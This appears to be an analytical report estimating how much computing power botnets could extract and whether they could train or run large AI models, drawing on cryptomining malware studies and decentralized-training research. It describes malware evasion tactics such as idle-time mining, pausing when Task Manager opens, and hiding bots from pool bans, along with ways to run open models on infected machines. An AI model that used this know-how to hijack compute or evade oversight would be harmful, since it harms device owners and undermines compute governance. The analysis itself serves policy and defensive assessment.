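BMControl, one of the ten, provides the best estimate of work per bot. Its bots fetched their instructions from a text-sharing site with a visitor counter, from which the team estimated that about 16,000 bots were online each day. Dividing BMControl's hash rate by this number gives 3.75 million guesses per second (MH/s) per bot. A low-end PC without a graphics card could do about 4 MH/s and a newer one about 20. The operators therefore got 94% of the bots' capacity if all were low-end PCs, but only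 19% if all were newer ones. The estimate is also rough because the team recorded the counter in August 2013, after BMControl had switched from Bitcoin to another currency.

The share is much lower if it includes every infected PC. An antivirus company told the team how many of its customers in each country had the malware. Scaling these counts up to all internet users suggests that BMControl had infected about 204,000 PCs. Its total of 60,000 MH/s then averages 0.29 MH/s per infected PC, or 7% of a low-end PC's full speed. Many of the other PCs were probably switched off, or their owners had already removed the malware.

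Another botnet, Redem, peaked at 100,000 MH/s from more than 100,000 IP addresses, according to a pool operator. That is at most 1 MH/s per address, or a quarter of a low-end PC's speed. The speed per machine was probably higher, since one PC can use several addresses.

Hash rates can't be converted directly into FLOP/s, because Bitcoin mining uses whole-number operations and AI mostly uses decimal ones. A rough alternative is to work out how many PCs at full speed would produce the same hash rate, then add up their peak FLOP/s. BMControl's hash rate matches that of 15,000 low-end PCs. If each had the 47 GFLOP/s peak of an office PC from 2010, their combined peak would be about 0.7 H100-equivalents.

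ZeroAccess was far larger, but the published figures for its total hash rate are based on assumptions. Symantec (2013) infected an old office computer with the malware and measured 1.5 MH/s, then multiplied the resulting income by 1.9 million bots as if all of them ran day and night. Wyke (2013), in a conference talk, assumed 500,000 bots at 4 MH/s, for a total of 2 million MH/s. Huang found one payment address that ZeroAccess used, and its hash rate peaked at close to 20,000 MH/s, or 1% of Wyke's total. The botnet probably had other addresses, so its true output is unknown.

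Specialized chips soon made Bitcoin mining on home computers pointless. Huang notes that a single dedicated mining system can make 13 trillion guesses per second, as many as 3.25 million low-end PCs. That is more than the whole ZeroAccess botnet could have made.

### Monero and Smominru

Operators then moved to Monero, a currency launched in 2014. Its mining method needs a lot of memory as well as processing power, which makes specialized chips less useful. Monero's developers also change the method from time to time, which makes chips built for the old version obsolete.

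In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) analyzed 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which about 1.2 million were mining programs or their supporting software. They grouped samples that shared payment addresses or servers into campaigns, then used mining pools' websites to look up how much each address had received. They found 2,235 Monero campaigns that had together mined about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all Monero in circulation, worth roughly $58 million when paid out. Since miners earn coins roughly in proportion to their hash rates, infected computers had probably done around 4% of all Monero mining up to then.

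The most profitable campaign, Freebuf, mined more than a fifth of that total. A pool operator told Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil that two of Freebuf's seven payment addresses had received work from 5,352 and 8,099 IP addresses. Another successful campaign used about 13,000. These counts may be too low, because some operators hide the size of their botnets by sending all the bots' work through one server. Still, they suggest that a mining business didn't need millions of bots.

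Changes to Monero's mining method showed how hard it can be to keep software up to date on infected machines. Only about 28% of the campaigns were still earning money after the April 2018 change, 11% after the October change and 3.5% after the March 2019 change. Some operators may have been slow to update. Until they did, their bots kept using the victims' electricity on guesses that the pools rejected.

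Smominru was one of the largest Monero-mining botnets with a published count of machines. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reports that researchers took over part of its control system in early 2018 and counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, most of them probably servers. The botnet mined about 24 Monero a day, then worth $8,500, or 1.6 cents per machine.

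Smominru's machines earned much less than they could have. SecurityWeek reported an estimate by the security group Talos that 1,000 infected systems would earn about $90,000 a year, or 25 cents a day each. Smominru's machines earned about 6.5% of that on average, close to the 7% for BMControl. The comparison assumes that Talos based its estimate on similar computers and a similar Monero price, and that all 526,000 machines were infected at the same time. If many had already been cleaned, the rest earned a higher share of the Talos estimate.

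At 6.5% of full capacity, Smominru's half a million computers did as much work as 34,000 machines running at full speed all day. If each of those machines was as fast as an office PC from 2020, their combined peak was about 13 H100-equivalents. Smominru's operators, whose income depended on using the computers, got the equivalent of fewer than two of Nvidia's eight-chip servers.

Dahan (2025), in *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, found a smaller campaign with similar results. Its roughly 1,400 active victims made a total of 800,000 guesses per second, or about 570 each. The campaign mined Zephyr, a currency that uses the same method as Monero. A typical four-core PC might manage 2,000 guesses per second at full speed, though fast desktops can do several times as many. If the victims were typical four-core PCs, the operator got about 29% of each active machine's computing power on average.

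Dahan also found a Monero campaign that had run for more than six years and was making 5.6 million guesses per second. At 570 guesses per second per bot, it had about 9,800 bots. Together they worked as fast as 2,800 typical PCs at full speed, which have a combined peak of about one H100-equivalent.

### What the computing power was worth

A bot's processor has rarely earned its operator more than a cent or two a day. BMControl made $46,301 in about a year, or 0.8 cents per bot per day if 16,000 bots were online throughout. Symantec calculated that its old PC would earn 41 cents a year, about a tenth of a cent a day. Smominru's machines earned 1.6 cents a day in 2018, when Monero's price was high. The Monero campaign that Dahan studied made $5.50 an hour in 2025, or about 1.3 cents per bot per day.

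These amounts depend heavily on the price of the currency and how many other people are mining it. Huang and colleagues showed that BMControl's income was $300 a day at one point and $30 at another. A graphics card could also raise a bot's income considerably. Huang estimated that in November 2013 a botnet of 10,000 low-end PCs would make about $31 a day, plus another $75 if a tenth of them had a graphics card capable of 100 MH/s.

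Mining was profitable mainly because someone else paid for the electricity. Symantec estimated that 1.9 million ZeroAccess bots would produce $2,165 worth of bitcoins a day while adding $560,887 to their owners' electricity bills, or about $259 of electricity for every dollar earned. Huang's estimates were lower. Electricity cost about 2.5 times what the operators earned for the part of ZeroAccess that the team could trace, and about 1.5 times for BMControl. Huang assumed a more efficient processor and cheaper electricity, and the bots in those estimates also earned more per guess than Symantec's test machine.

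ZeroAccess's operators eventually disabled mining. Wyke calculated that half a million bots would earn $6,445 a day from mining at $100 per bitcoin. The botnet's click fraud, which used bots to fake human clicks on advertisements, was bringing in $90,000 to $200,000 a day. Wyke suggested that the operators might also have found bitcoins too unstable or too hard to cash out, or worried that mining attracted attention.

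Operators still seem to find other uses of the largest botnets more profitable than mining cryptocurrency. Akamai estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf had together infected 1 to 4 million devices, and described their business as attacks for hire. A TV box's slow processor would earn very little from mining, but the box can still flood a website with traffic.

### Why a hidden program gets less than a welcome one

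Heavy computing is difficult to hide from a PC's owner. Symantec's test machine used 60 watts when idle and 136 when mining. Almost all the extra power turns into heat, so the fans run faster and louder. Mining nonstop would add 29 cents a day, or about $9 a month, to the owner's electricity bill. Dahan points out that even non-technical owners know how fast their computer normally runs, and may take a slow one to a professional who can easily find the cause.

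One solution is to use only part of the processor, such as the 30% to 40% that NSFOCUS reported. Another is to mine only when nobody is using the computer. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found an online service that sold custom mining malware for $13. Its features included idle-time mining and pausing whenever the owner opened Task Manager, the Windows tool that shows which programs are using the processor.

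Waiting for idle time limits how long malware can run, because many people switch their PCs off when they finish using them. BMControl's hash rate was usually lowest around 3 a.m. UTC, which is early morning in Bulgaria, where about half of its victims lived. Dahan saw a similar 24-hour cycle in a campaign that seemed to target Russian speakers and disguised its malware as cheating tools for games such as Fortnite and Roblox. Gamers are likely to have good graphics cards, but they would quickly notice if malware slowed down a game, so an operator would need them to stop playing and leave the PC on.

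Smominru's low income per machine is more surprising because servers stay on all night. Akamai found from the attackers' logs that they tracked how busy the victims' processors were. A company's technicians may monitor the same numbers, and a server busy with its normal work has less computing power to spare.

Some operators don't try to hide. Many infect as many machines as possible and accept that they will lose some, Dahan writes. This could suit someone who needs a lot of computing power for a few days, but an operator with a longer job would have to keep finding new victims.

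Mining pools also limit what botnets can earn, through restrictions that wouldn't affect other kinds of computing. Pools often ban accounts that receive work from thousands of weak machines, so criminals on underground forums recommended keeping a mining botnet below 2,000 bots or hiding the bots behind a proxy server. When one pool banned a botnet called HitmanUK, its operator knocked the pool offline for a few hours, and the pool restored the account. Bots that hide behind a proxy all depend on it. In 2025, Dahan posed as a bot to send wrong answers through the proxy of the six-year Monero campaign. The pool banned the proxy, and its hash rate fell from 3.3 million guesses per second to zero.

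### What volunteers have supplied

Volunteer computing avoids most of these problems. The owners know the program is there, and many leave their computers on for it or choose fast hardware. Volunteer projects therefore give a rough upper limit on the share of a home computer's power that an outsider could get, although a botnet can include more machines.

Folding@home simulates how proteins move. Its scientists divide each problem into small simulations, called work units, that run independently of one another, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*.

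Folding@home peaked in 2020, when the pandemic brought in many new volunteers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the peak as 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. That equals 2,430 H100s, or 28 times the peak of two million TV boxes. About 190,000 gaming PCs with an RTX 3060 could supply the same computing power if their cards ran at full 32-bit speed.

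The peak was brief, and participation fell over the following months. Volunteers' computers contact the project mainly to collect work units and return results, so the project has to estimate its total speed from the number and types of devices taking part. The estimate could be too high if many devices were slower than expected or ran only part of the time. Even if it was accurate, Colossus 2 has about 600 times as much peak computing power.

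SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life, shows how little power each volunteer's computer can contribute. Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* analyzed more than 330,000 of its computers and reported that the project had sustained about 60 TFLOP/s for several years. If those computers supplied all of it, each contributed an average of 0.18 GFLOP/s, compared with a 32-bit peak of 11.2 GFLOP/s for a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, a common processor in the early 2000s.

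SETI@home therefore got about 1.6% of its computers' peak speed if they were all Pentium 4s, or about 3% if they were half as fast on average. The owners had volunteered these machines, and the program needed almost no communication. Part of the loss came from computers that were off or busy with something else. Much of the rest probably came from the software, since ordinary programs seldom use every part of a processor at once.

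### The share of peak that an operator could extract

The extraction share is the fraction of the machines' combined peak computing power that an operator receives as useful work. For all infected machines, it is the product of three factors from the earlier formula: the share of machines online, the share of each machine taken, and the efficiency on the task.

Mining income can be used to estimate the first two factors together. Smominru earned about 6.5% of what its machines could have mined at full speed, and BMControl about 7%. The Torpig and NSFOCUS figures suggest a similar value. If 27% of infected PCs are online and malware uses 40% of each one's computing power, the operator gets 11% of the total. Values from 5% to 30% therefore seem plausible, with 10% as a reasonable middle estimate.

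The mining comparisons measure malware against the same program at full speed rather than against the hardware's theoretical peak, so estimating efficiency requires other evidence. On the type of processor found in TV boxes, carefully written matrix code reached from 13% to more than 70% of the peak. For independent tasks on a mixture of home devices, 15% to 50% of the peak is a reasonable range.

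| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed work obtained per infected machine | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Share taken of each machine that is online | 30% | 40% | 90% |
| Efficiency on independent tasks | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| **Extraction share, all infected machines** | 0.75% | 3% | 15% |
| **Extraction share, machines online at once** | 4.5% | 12% | 45% |

Multiplying the first and third rows gives the share for all infected machines, and multiplying the second and third gives the share for machines online at once. SETI@home's 1.6% to 3% is in the lower part of the range for all infected machines, even though people volunteered their computers. The upper end of that range is therefore probably optimistic for a botnet that has to stay hidden.

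NetNut's two million TV boxes were nearly always on, so the last row applies to them. An operator might get about 10 H100-equivalents of useful work from their peak of 86, with a range of 4 to 39. 911 S5 had 200,000 PCs available at one time. If a tenth of them had an RTX 3060, the middle estimate is about 70 H100-equivalents from a peak of 579. The most favorable botnet the evidence allows, with 6 million devices online, including 60,000 gaming PCs, would supply about 220 from a peak of 1,800.

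AI clusters also fall short of their peak, but by less. At 40% of its peak, Colossus 2 would deliver 590,000 H100-equivalents of useful work. That is about 57,000 times the middle estimate for NetNut, compared with a ratio of 17,000 between their peaks. Even the 57,000 ratio holds only if each TV box can finish its task without waiting for the others.

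## Could a botnet train a frontier model?

Training makes machines wait for each other far more often than mining or protein folding does. In the usual method, each machine has its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. One training step goes as follows:

1. Each machine runs some text through its copy and measures how badly the copy predicted each next token.
2. It works backward through the model to calculate gradients, which are proposed changes to the weights.
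3. The machines send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Every machine makes the same averaged change to its weights, so the copies match again.

No machine can start the next training step until it receives the average of all the machines' updates. Inside a data center, the machines average their updates several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

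Epoch AI calculated how long the same process would take over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 steps. If each machine sends and receives one 32-bit number per weight in every step, the time per step is:

*2 × 671 × 10^9 weights × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days*

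The whole run would take about 5,000 years. Adding machines would not shorten it, because each one would still have to send a full set of gradients. At this speed, the machines could synchronize a model of at most about 600 million weights in ten minutes.

A million home PCs could together send about as much data per second as the chips in two AI servers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the average US home connection as 310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads, so a million PCs could send 57 terabits per second. A single H100 can send about 3.6 terabits per second to the other chips in its server, so two servers with eight H100s each can send about 58 terabits per second.

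### How machines can communicate less

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each machine trains its copy for many steps without contacting the others, then sends out the change in its weights since the last exchange. The machines average these changes, apply the result to the old weights and continue from the same point. Exchanging updates only every 500 steps cut traffic 500-fold and reduced performance only slightly. That would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch's example to about ten. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which by Rahman's estimate wastes 2% to 10% of the computing power.

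Machines can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a strong version of this, which they used to train a model with 72 billion weights. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number took 2 bits and its position in the block took 12, so the saving was:

*(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146*

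Participants stored whatever they left out of one update and added it to the next, so little information was lost permanently. They exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, which brought the total compression to more than 4,000-fold. Rahman estimates that this much compression wastes about 1% of the computing power.

In this scheme, however, every participant downloads every other participant's update. For Covenant-72B an update was about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 participants each one downloaded about 40 gigabytes per exchange. With 10,000 participants it would be 20 terabytes, which takes six days to download at 310 Mbps. A botnet would need some way to combine updates before they reach each participant. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* proposes an alternative in which the machines compute only an approximate average, but the experiments used models of no more than about a billion weights.

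Machines can also communicate while their processors keep working. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them one after another in the background, so the machines work with slightly outdated weights. Combined with infrequent exchanges and 4-bit numbers, this technique reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with the ordinary method.

Google has taken this furthest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, which is still about 15 times the average US home upload speed.

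### Splitting one model among many machines

DiLoCo and its variants normally require each participant to hold a full copy of the model. SWARM, a method from 2023, instead gives each machine a few of the model's layers. A machine passes its activations (intermediate results) to one that holds the next layers, and gradients travel back the same way. Several machines hold the same layers, so if one disappears, another can do its work. The method works better for large models than for small ones. Doubling a layer's width doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a larger share of their time calculating.

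The activations are still large. In the model described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), each token's activation has 5,120 numbers. Sending the activations for 4,096 tokens in full would take 671 megabits, or more than three seconds at 200 Mbps. The team, from Pluralis Research, built the layers so that their outputs always stay within a small set of possible directions. A machine therefore only has to send about 51 numbers per token, and the next machine can reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. Pluralis calls models of this kind Protocol Models.

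The 100-fold saving requires a more restricted model, with 8.6 billion weights instead of the about 12 billion in an ordinary model with layers of the same dimensions. Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their weights in agreement, so every 20 steps they average a different 5% of them in the background.

### The penalty for many copies

Averaging works less well as the number of copies grows, because copies that train separately can find different solutions, and the average of two good solutions may be a bad one. From results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI concludes that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for N copies is:

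*penalty = 1.5^(log₈ N) ≈ N^0.195*

The formula gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 copies, which is Epoch's own naive figure, and about 15 for a million copies. But the formula is based on only eight copies, so the figure for a million is an extrapolation to 125,000 times as many, and nobody has tested anything close to that number.

The true penalty could well be larger. Rahman's model, based on experiments with at most 16 copies, predicts that a run on 625 groups of data-center chips would keep only 15% of its computing power. That is a 6.6-fold loss, compared with 3.5-fold under Epoch's formula, although Rahman's figure also includes the smaller losses from compression and infrequent exchanges. The penalty seems to be smaller for large models than for small ones, and the operator can reduce it by splitting each copy among more machines, so that there are fewer copies to average.

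### Models that people have trained over the internet

In 2021, volunteers pooled consumer hardware for a small training run. It took 22 days and would have taken more than three months on a server with eight older data-center chips, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). The table lists four larger projects.

| Run | What it trained | Machines | Network | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
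| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s in total | 8.3 minutes of exchange after every 38 minutes of work | 6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | An existing model with 32 billion weights | More than 800 nodes | No figure | No figure |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | 500 Mbps down, 110 up | 4.8 × 10^23 |
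| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens | About 60 contributors at a time, plus 44 company machines | Contributors' median download speed 703 Mbps | 3.1 × 10^22 |

Epoch AI puts two other runs, Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B, between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a model trained over the internet can perform well. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. The machines spent 94.5% of their time computing.

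But suitable hardware meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, equal to about 18 H100s or 700 gaming PCs. The eight chips exchanged data over fast internal links and needed only one internet connection between them. That connection was probably faster than the stated 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a 2-gigabyte update would take about 145 seconds and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report that the whole exchange took an average of 70 seconds.

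INTELLECT-2 used many more nodes because its task was easier to divide. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and its developers reward the better answers. Most of the machines only had to write answers, which they could do independently with a version of the model a few steps out of date. Writing the answers used about four times as much computing power as the training itself. But each full copy of the model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than the combined memory of five RTX 3060 cards.

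Adapting an existing model also takes much less computation than training a new one. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that a new compression method sped up adaptation over slow connections more than 40-fold, with no loss of quality. A botnet with good graphics cards might therefore be able to adapt a small open model, even if it could never train one from scratch.

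Pluralis-8B, a 40-day training run in May and June 2026, comes closest to a botnet's conditions. A total of 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joined and left without warning. For each unit of theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. It used about 24% of its hardware's peak computing power.

Even so, few infected PCs could have joined. Avraham and colleagues required a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 Mbps. The contributors' machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so many were probably servers or professional workstations. Pluralis also ran the first and last groups of layers only on its own machines, and supplied four machines for each group in between. If all 44 of these machines had the same type of card,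 the company supplied more than half of the run's computing power. The whole run peaked at only about 40 H100-equivalents, less than half the theoretical peak of NetNut's TV boxes.

### What a botnet would make harder

Memory is the first obstacle. Training has to store each weight along with its gradient and usually two running averages, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. An RTX 3060 with 12 gigabytes could therefore hold a full copy of a model with at most 750 million weights, and fewer in practice because activations need space too. A TV box with 1 gigabyte free could hold about 60 million weights, a fifth of one layer in Pluralis-8B.

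Splitting the model helps PCs more than it helps TV boxes. In Pluralis-8B, a contributor's graphics card held about 0.9 billion weights, and the computer's ordinary memory held the two running averages. Scaling by memory, a 12-gigabyte card might hold about half a billion weights. The malware would also take up several gigabytes of the PC's ordinary memory, which could slow the PC enough for the owner to notice.

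A botnet would also have trouble connecting its machines to each other. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and routers that hide private addresses among the main obstacles to training across institutions. Pluralis rejected machines that others could not reach directly, which would probably have excluded most of Torpig's PCs. Participants in Covenant-72B avoided the problem by uploading their updates to a commercial storage service and downloading everyone else's from there. A botnet operator could do the same, but the storage company could close the accounts.

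Slow machines delay the rest if each round of training has to wait for all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's solution, in which a central program waits briefly for slower groups of chips, then merges the updates that are ready, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. Pluralis sent more text to faster machines, and in tests with a model of a billion weights, training still worked when some machines did ten times as much work as others. Speeds would vary more in a botnet, so the operator would probably leave out PCs without a good graphics card.

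Machines that drop out cause more trouble, even in a data center. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Google simulated training on 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. The chips spent only 18% of their time on useful work with ordinary training, and 86% when divided into 16 independent groups. But a million home PCs that are each switched off once a day would drop out a million times a day, compared with about 6,600 failures a day among Google's simulated chips.

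A daily rise and fall in numbers is easier to handle. In another Google experiment, the number of groups repeatedly rose from 4 to 16 and fell back, as it might between day and night. The extra groups cut the training time by 38% without making the model worse.

A home PC would have difficulty catching up with the training run after being off. A machine that joined Pluralis-8B late spent 400 steps updating its weights and then 100 steps warming up before its work counted. At about 50 seconds per step, that took about seven hours. This was a small part of the three or four days that contributors stayed on average. A PC that is on 27% of the time, like those in the Torpig botnet, runs for about six and a half hours a day and would be switched off before it had caught up. A faster procedure is possible, since Pluralis's own machines copied the current weights from each other over fast connections.

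Training also slows if too many machines miss the averaging. In Avraham and colleagues' tests, it slowed markedly when participation stayed below about 85%, then recovered once the failing machines were gone. Shutdowns alone would not push a botnet below that level, because an averaging round took at most two and a half minutes, and fewer than 1% of PCs that are on for six and a half hours would switch off in that time. Unreliable home connections would be more likely to reduce participation that far.

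The operator also can't be sure that every bot is genuine. Security researchers have joined many botnets, and one who joined a training run could send harmful updates, just as Dahan sent wrong answers to a mining pool. Covenant-72B tested contributions on sample text before using them, and Pluralis checked that its contributors ran unmodified software. Both checks need computers that the operator trusts, which defenders could target in a takedown.

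A run of 100 days leaves plenty of time for a takedown. Kimwolf lost several control servers within days. A takedown would not necessarily destroy the work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Pluralis did so every 500 steps, or about every seven hours. An operator with a saved copy could resume later, but only after finding enough new machines.

### The case that engineers can solve these problems

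Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical barrier prevents volunteers from training a model together, although internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data center. In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI expected that developers could combine most of the remedies, so bandwidth would not limit these runs anytime soon. It also expected that good engineering could deal with mixed and unreliable hardware. Later runs support both expectations. Covenant-72B showed that heavy compression works on a large model, and the Pluralis-8B run continued despite 607 departures.

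However, some of the evidence concerns networks unlike a botnet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking their own data centers and communities training over the internet. Google's experiments belong to the first kind, as does the plan in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* for a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites. These sites have thousands of chips behind each connection, and their owners decide when to turn the chips off.

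Epoch concludes that developers will find it harder to gather enough computing power than to use it over slow connections. Training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but their growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B, which Rahman described in May 2026 as the largest published run based on DiLoCo, is no larger than the top of Epoch's range for earlier runs.

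To judge how far such networks could grow, Epoch looked at Folding@home and Bitcoin mining. At its peak speed for 100 days, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model like GPT-4 from 2023. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But miners buy specialized machines because they expect to profit from them, while a botnet operator has to use whatever the victims own.

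### What a million PCs could train in 100 days

Suppose an operator has infected a million PCs and a tenth of them have an RTX 3060. The other 900,000 are too slow to include. If 27% of the PCs with that card are online at a time, the operator can use 27,000 graphics cards. The first column of figures below assumes that the malware uses 40% of each card's capacity, that training reaches 24% of peak, as it did for Pluralis-8B, and that PCs spend half their working time catching up. The second column gives a ceiling that no real botnet could reach, based on a million gaming PCs that are always on and not being used by their owners.

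| | A million infected PCs | A million gaming PCs, always on |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards online at once | 27,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Peak FLOP/s | 6.9 × 10^17 | 2.55 × 10^19 |
| Share of each card taken | 40% | 100% |
| Training efficiency | 24% | 24% |
| Working time left after catching up | 50% | 100% |
| FLOP in 100 days | 2.9 × 10^23 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Copies of the model | 500 | 1,500 |
| Penalty for averaging the copies | 3.4 | 4.2 |
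| Equivalent FLOP in one data center | 8.5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| **Largest well-trained model** | **27 billion weights** | **320 billion weights** |

The last row uses a common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla after the model that made it known, that a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight. At six operations per weight per token, a model with N weights then needs:

*6 × N × 20N = 120 × N² FLOP*

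At half a billion weights per card, one copy of the 27-billion-weight model takes about 53 PCs, so 27,000 PCs can hold about 500 copies. The penalty is then calculated with Epoch's formula, and would be higher if Rahman's model is more accurate.

If the operator could match Pluralis's compression, delays between machines would matter more than bandwidth. Each card would need about five seconds to process a 4,096-token text, while sending the activations and gradients at 57 Mbps would take about a quarter of a second with the compression and 24 seconds without it. The delays would add up because every text has to pass through 53 homes and back. Pluralis-8B had only seven groups of layers, so the assumed efficiency of 24% is generous.

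A model with 27 billion weights could be useful but would be far from the frontier. Training it would take 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/5,900 of the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 1/59,000 of the 5 × 10^27 FLOP likely used by the largest training run in late 2026. Colossus 2, running at 40% of its peak, could do the same training in less than two and a half minutes.

Training a model at the ceiling of 320 billion weights would pose problems that more computing power would not solve. If the model had 100 layers, each would contain about 3 billion weights, six times what one card can hold, so the operator would have to split each layer among several homes. Data centers split layers over their fastest links. Another option is a model made of many separate "experts", each small enough to fit on one machine. Learning@home, a method designed for such models, has not worked in practice beyond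 257 million weights, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models*.

Keeping a million graphics cards busy also means processing about 4 billion tokens at once, if each card works on one 4,096-token text. The run would then have time for only about 6,600 successive updates, compared with 60,000 for Pluralis-8B and 235,000 in Epoch's example. Fewer, larger updates eventually waste computing power, because averaging over more text makes each update more accurate but doesn't let the model learn proportionally more from it. Even without that waste, the million gaming PCs would do in 100 days what Colossus 2 could do in about six hours.

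The estimate of the million infected PCs' computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, mainly because the share with good graphics cards and the time lost to catching up are guesses. Model size grows only with the square root of compute, so the largest model they could train would have between about 8 and 85 billion weights.

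## Could a botnet run a capable model that already exists?

A botnet operator can download a capable model instead of training one, because developers publish the weights of many models. *Defense Against The Super-Worms*, a forum post, predicted that hackers would soon run models with 405 billion weights across infected devices.

Running a model suits scattered computers much better than training one, because each PC can load its own copy and answer requests without contacting the others. A 1,000-token answer is about 4 kilobytes, while Covenant-72B's participants exchanged 2-gigabyte updates during training. If an owner switches off a PC, the operator only has to send the request to another machine.

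As with a single H100, the main limits are memory size and memory bandwidth. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, so the speed of this phase, called prefill, depends mostly on FLOP/s. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Bandwidth matters most in decoding because the chip has to read the active weights (those the model uses for that token) for each token. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two phases suit different hardware.

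Compression makes a model both smaller and faster to run. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the model to a quarter of its size, so the chip has a quarter as much data to read. Milder compression, to 8 bits, barely reduces quality. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) compared two models with about 175 billion weights each at 16 and 8 bits, and each model's average score on three benchmarks changed by less than half a point. Compression to 4 bits usually reduces quality somewhat more.

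### A small model on one PC

At 4 bits, a model with 15 billion weights takes up 7.5 gigabytes. It fits in the RTX 3060's 12 gigabytes, and the card can read 360 gigabytes per second. If real software reaches 60% of that speed, the card produces:

*360 gigabytes per second × 60% ÷ 7.5 gigabytes ≈ 29 tokens per second*

That is faster than most people read. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 1 of the 35 milliseconds, so most of the card's processing power goes unused. Prefill uses more of that power. At half its peak speed, the card would process an 8,000-token prompt, or about 6,000 words, in 19 seconds. With a 1,000-token answer, the whole request would take about 54 seconds.

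The next table repeats this estimate for other devices. The memory speeds for the laptop and the office PC are assumptions, and the TV box figures use speeds Klein and colleagues measured on similar chips.

| Device | Model, at 4 bits per weight | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Tokens per second | Time to process an 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC (RTX 3060) | 15 billion weights, 7.5 GB | 360 | 29 | 19 seconds |
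| AI laptop | 8 billion weights, 4 GB | 120 | 18 | 13 seconds |
| Office PC, 2020 | 4 billion weights, 2 GB | 40 | 12 | 5.6 minutes |
| TV box | 1 billion weights, 0.5 GB | 2.1 | 3 | 44 minutes |

Office PCs were left out of the training estimate, but they are more useful for running a model. The gaming PC has 66 times the office PC's peak FLOP/s but only nine times its memory bandwidth. An office PC could therefore generate text with a small model at a usable speed, though it would be slow to start responding to a long prompt.

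### How many copies a million infected PCs could run

In the training estimate, a million infected PCs gave the operator 27,000 RTX 3060 cards online at a time. Each card could run a copy of the 15-billion-weight model, but only while the PC's owner wasn't playing a game. If the malware runs 40% of the time, about 10,800 copies are working at any moment. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, they would together generate about 200,000 tokens per second.

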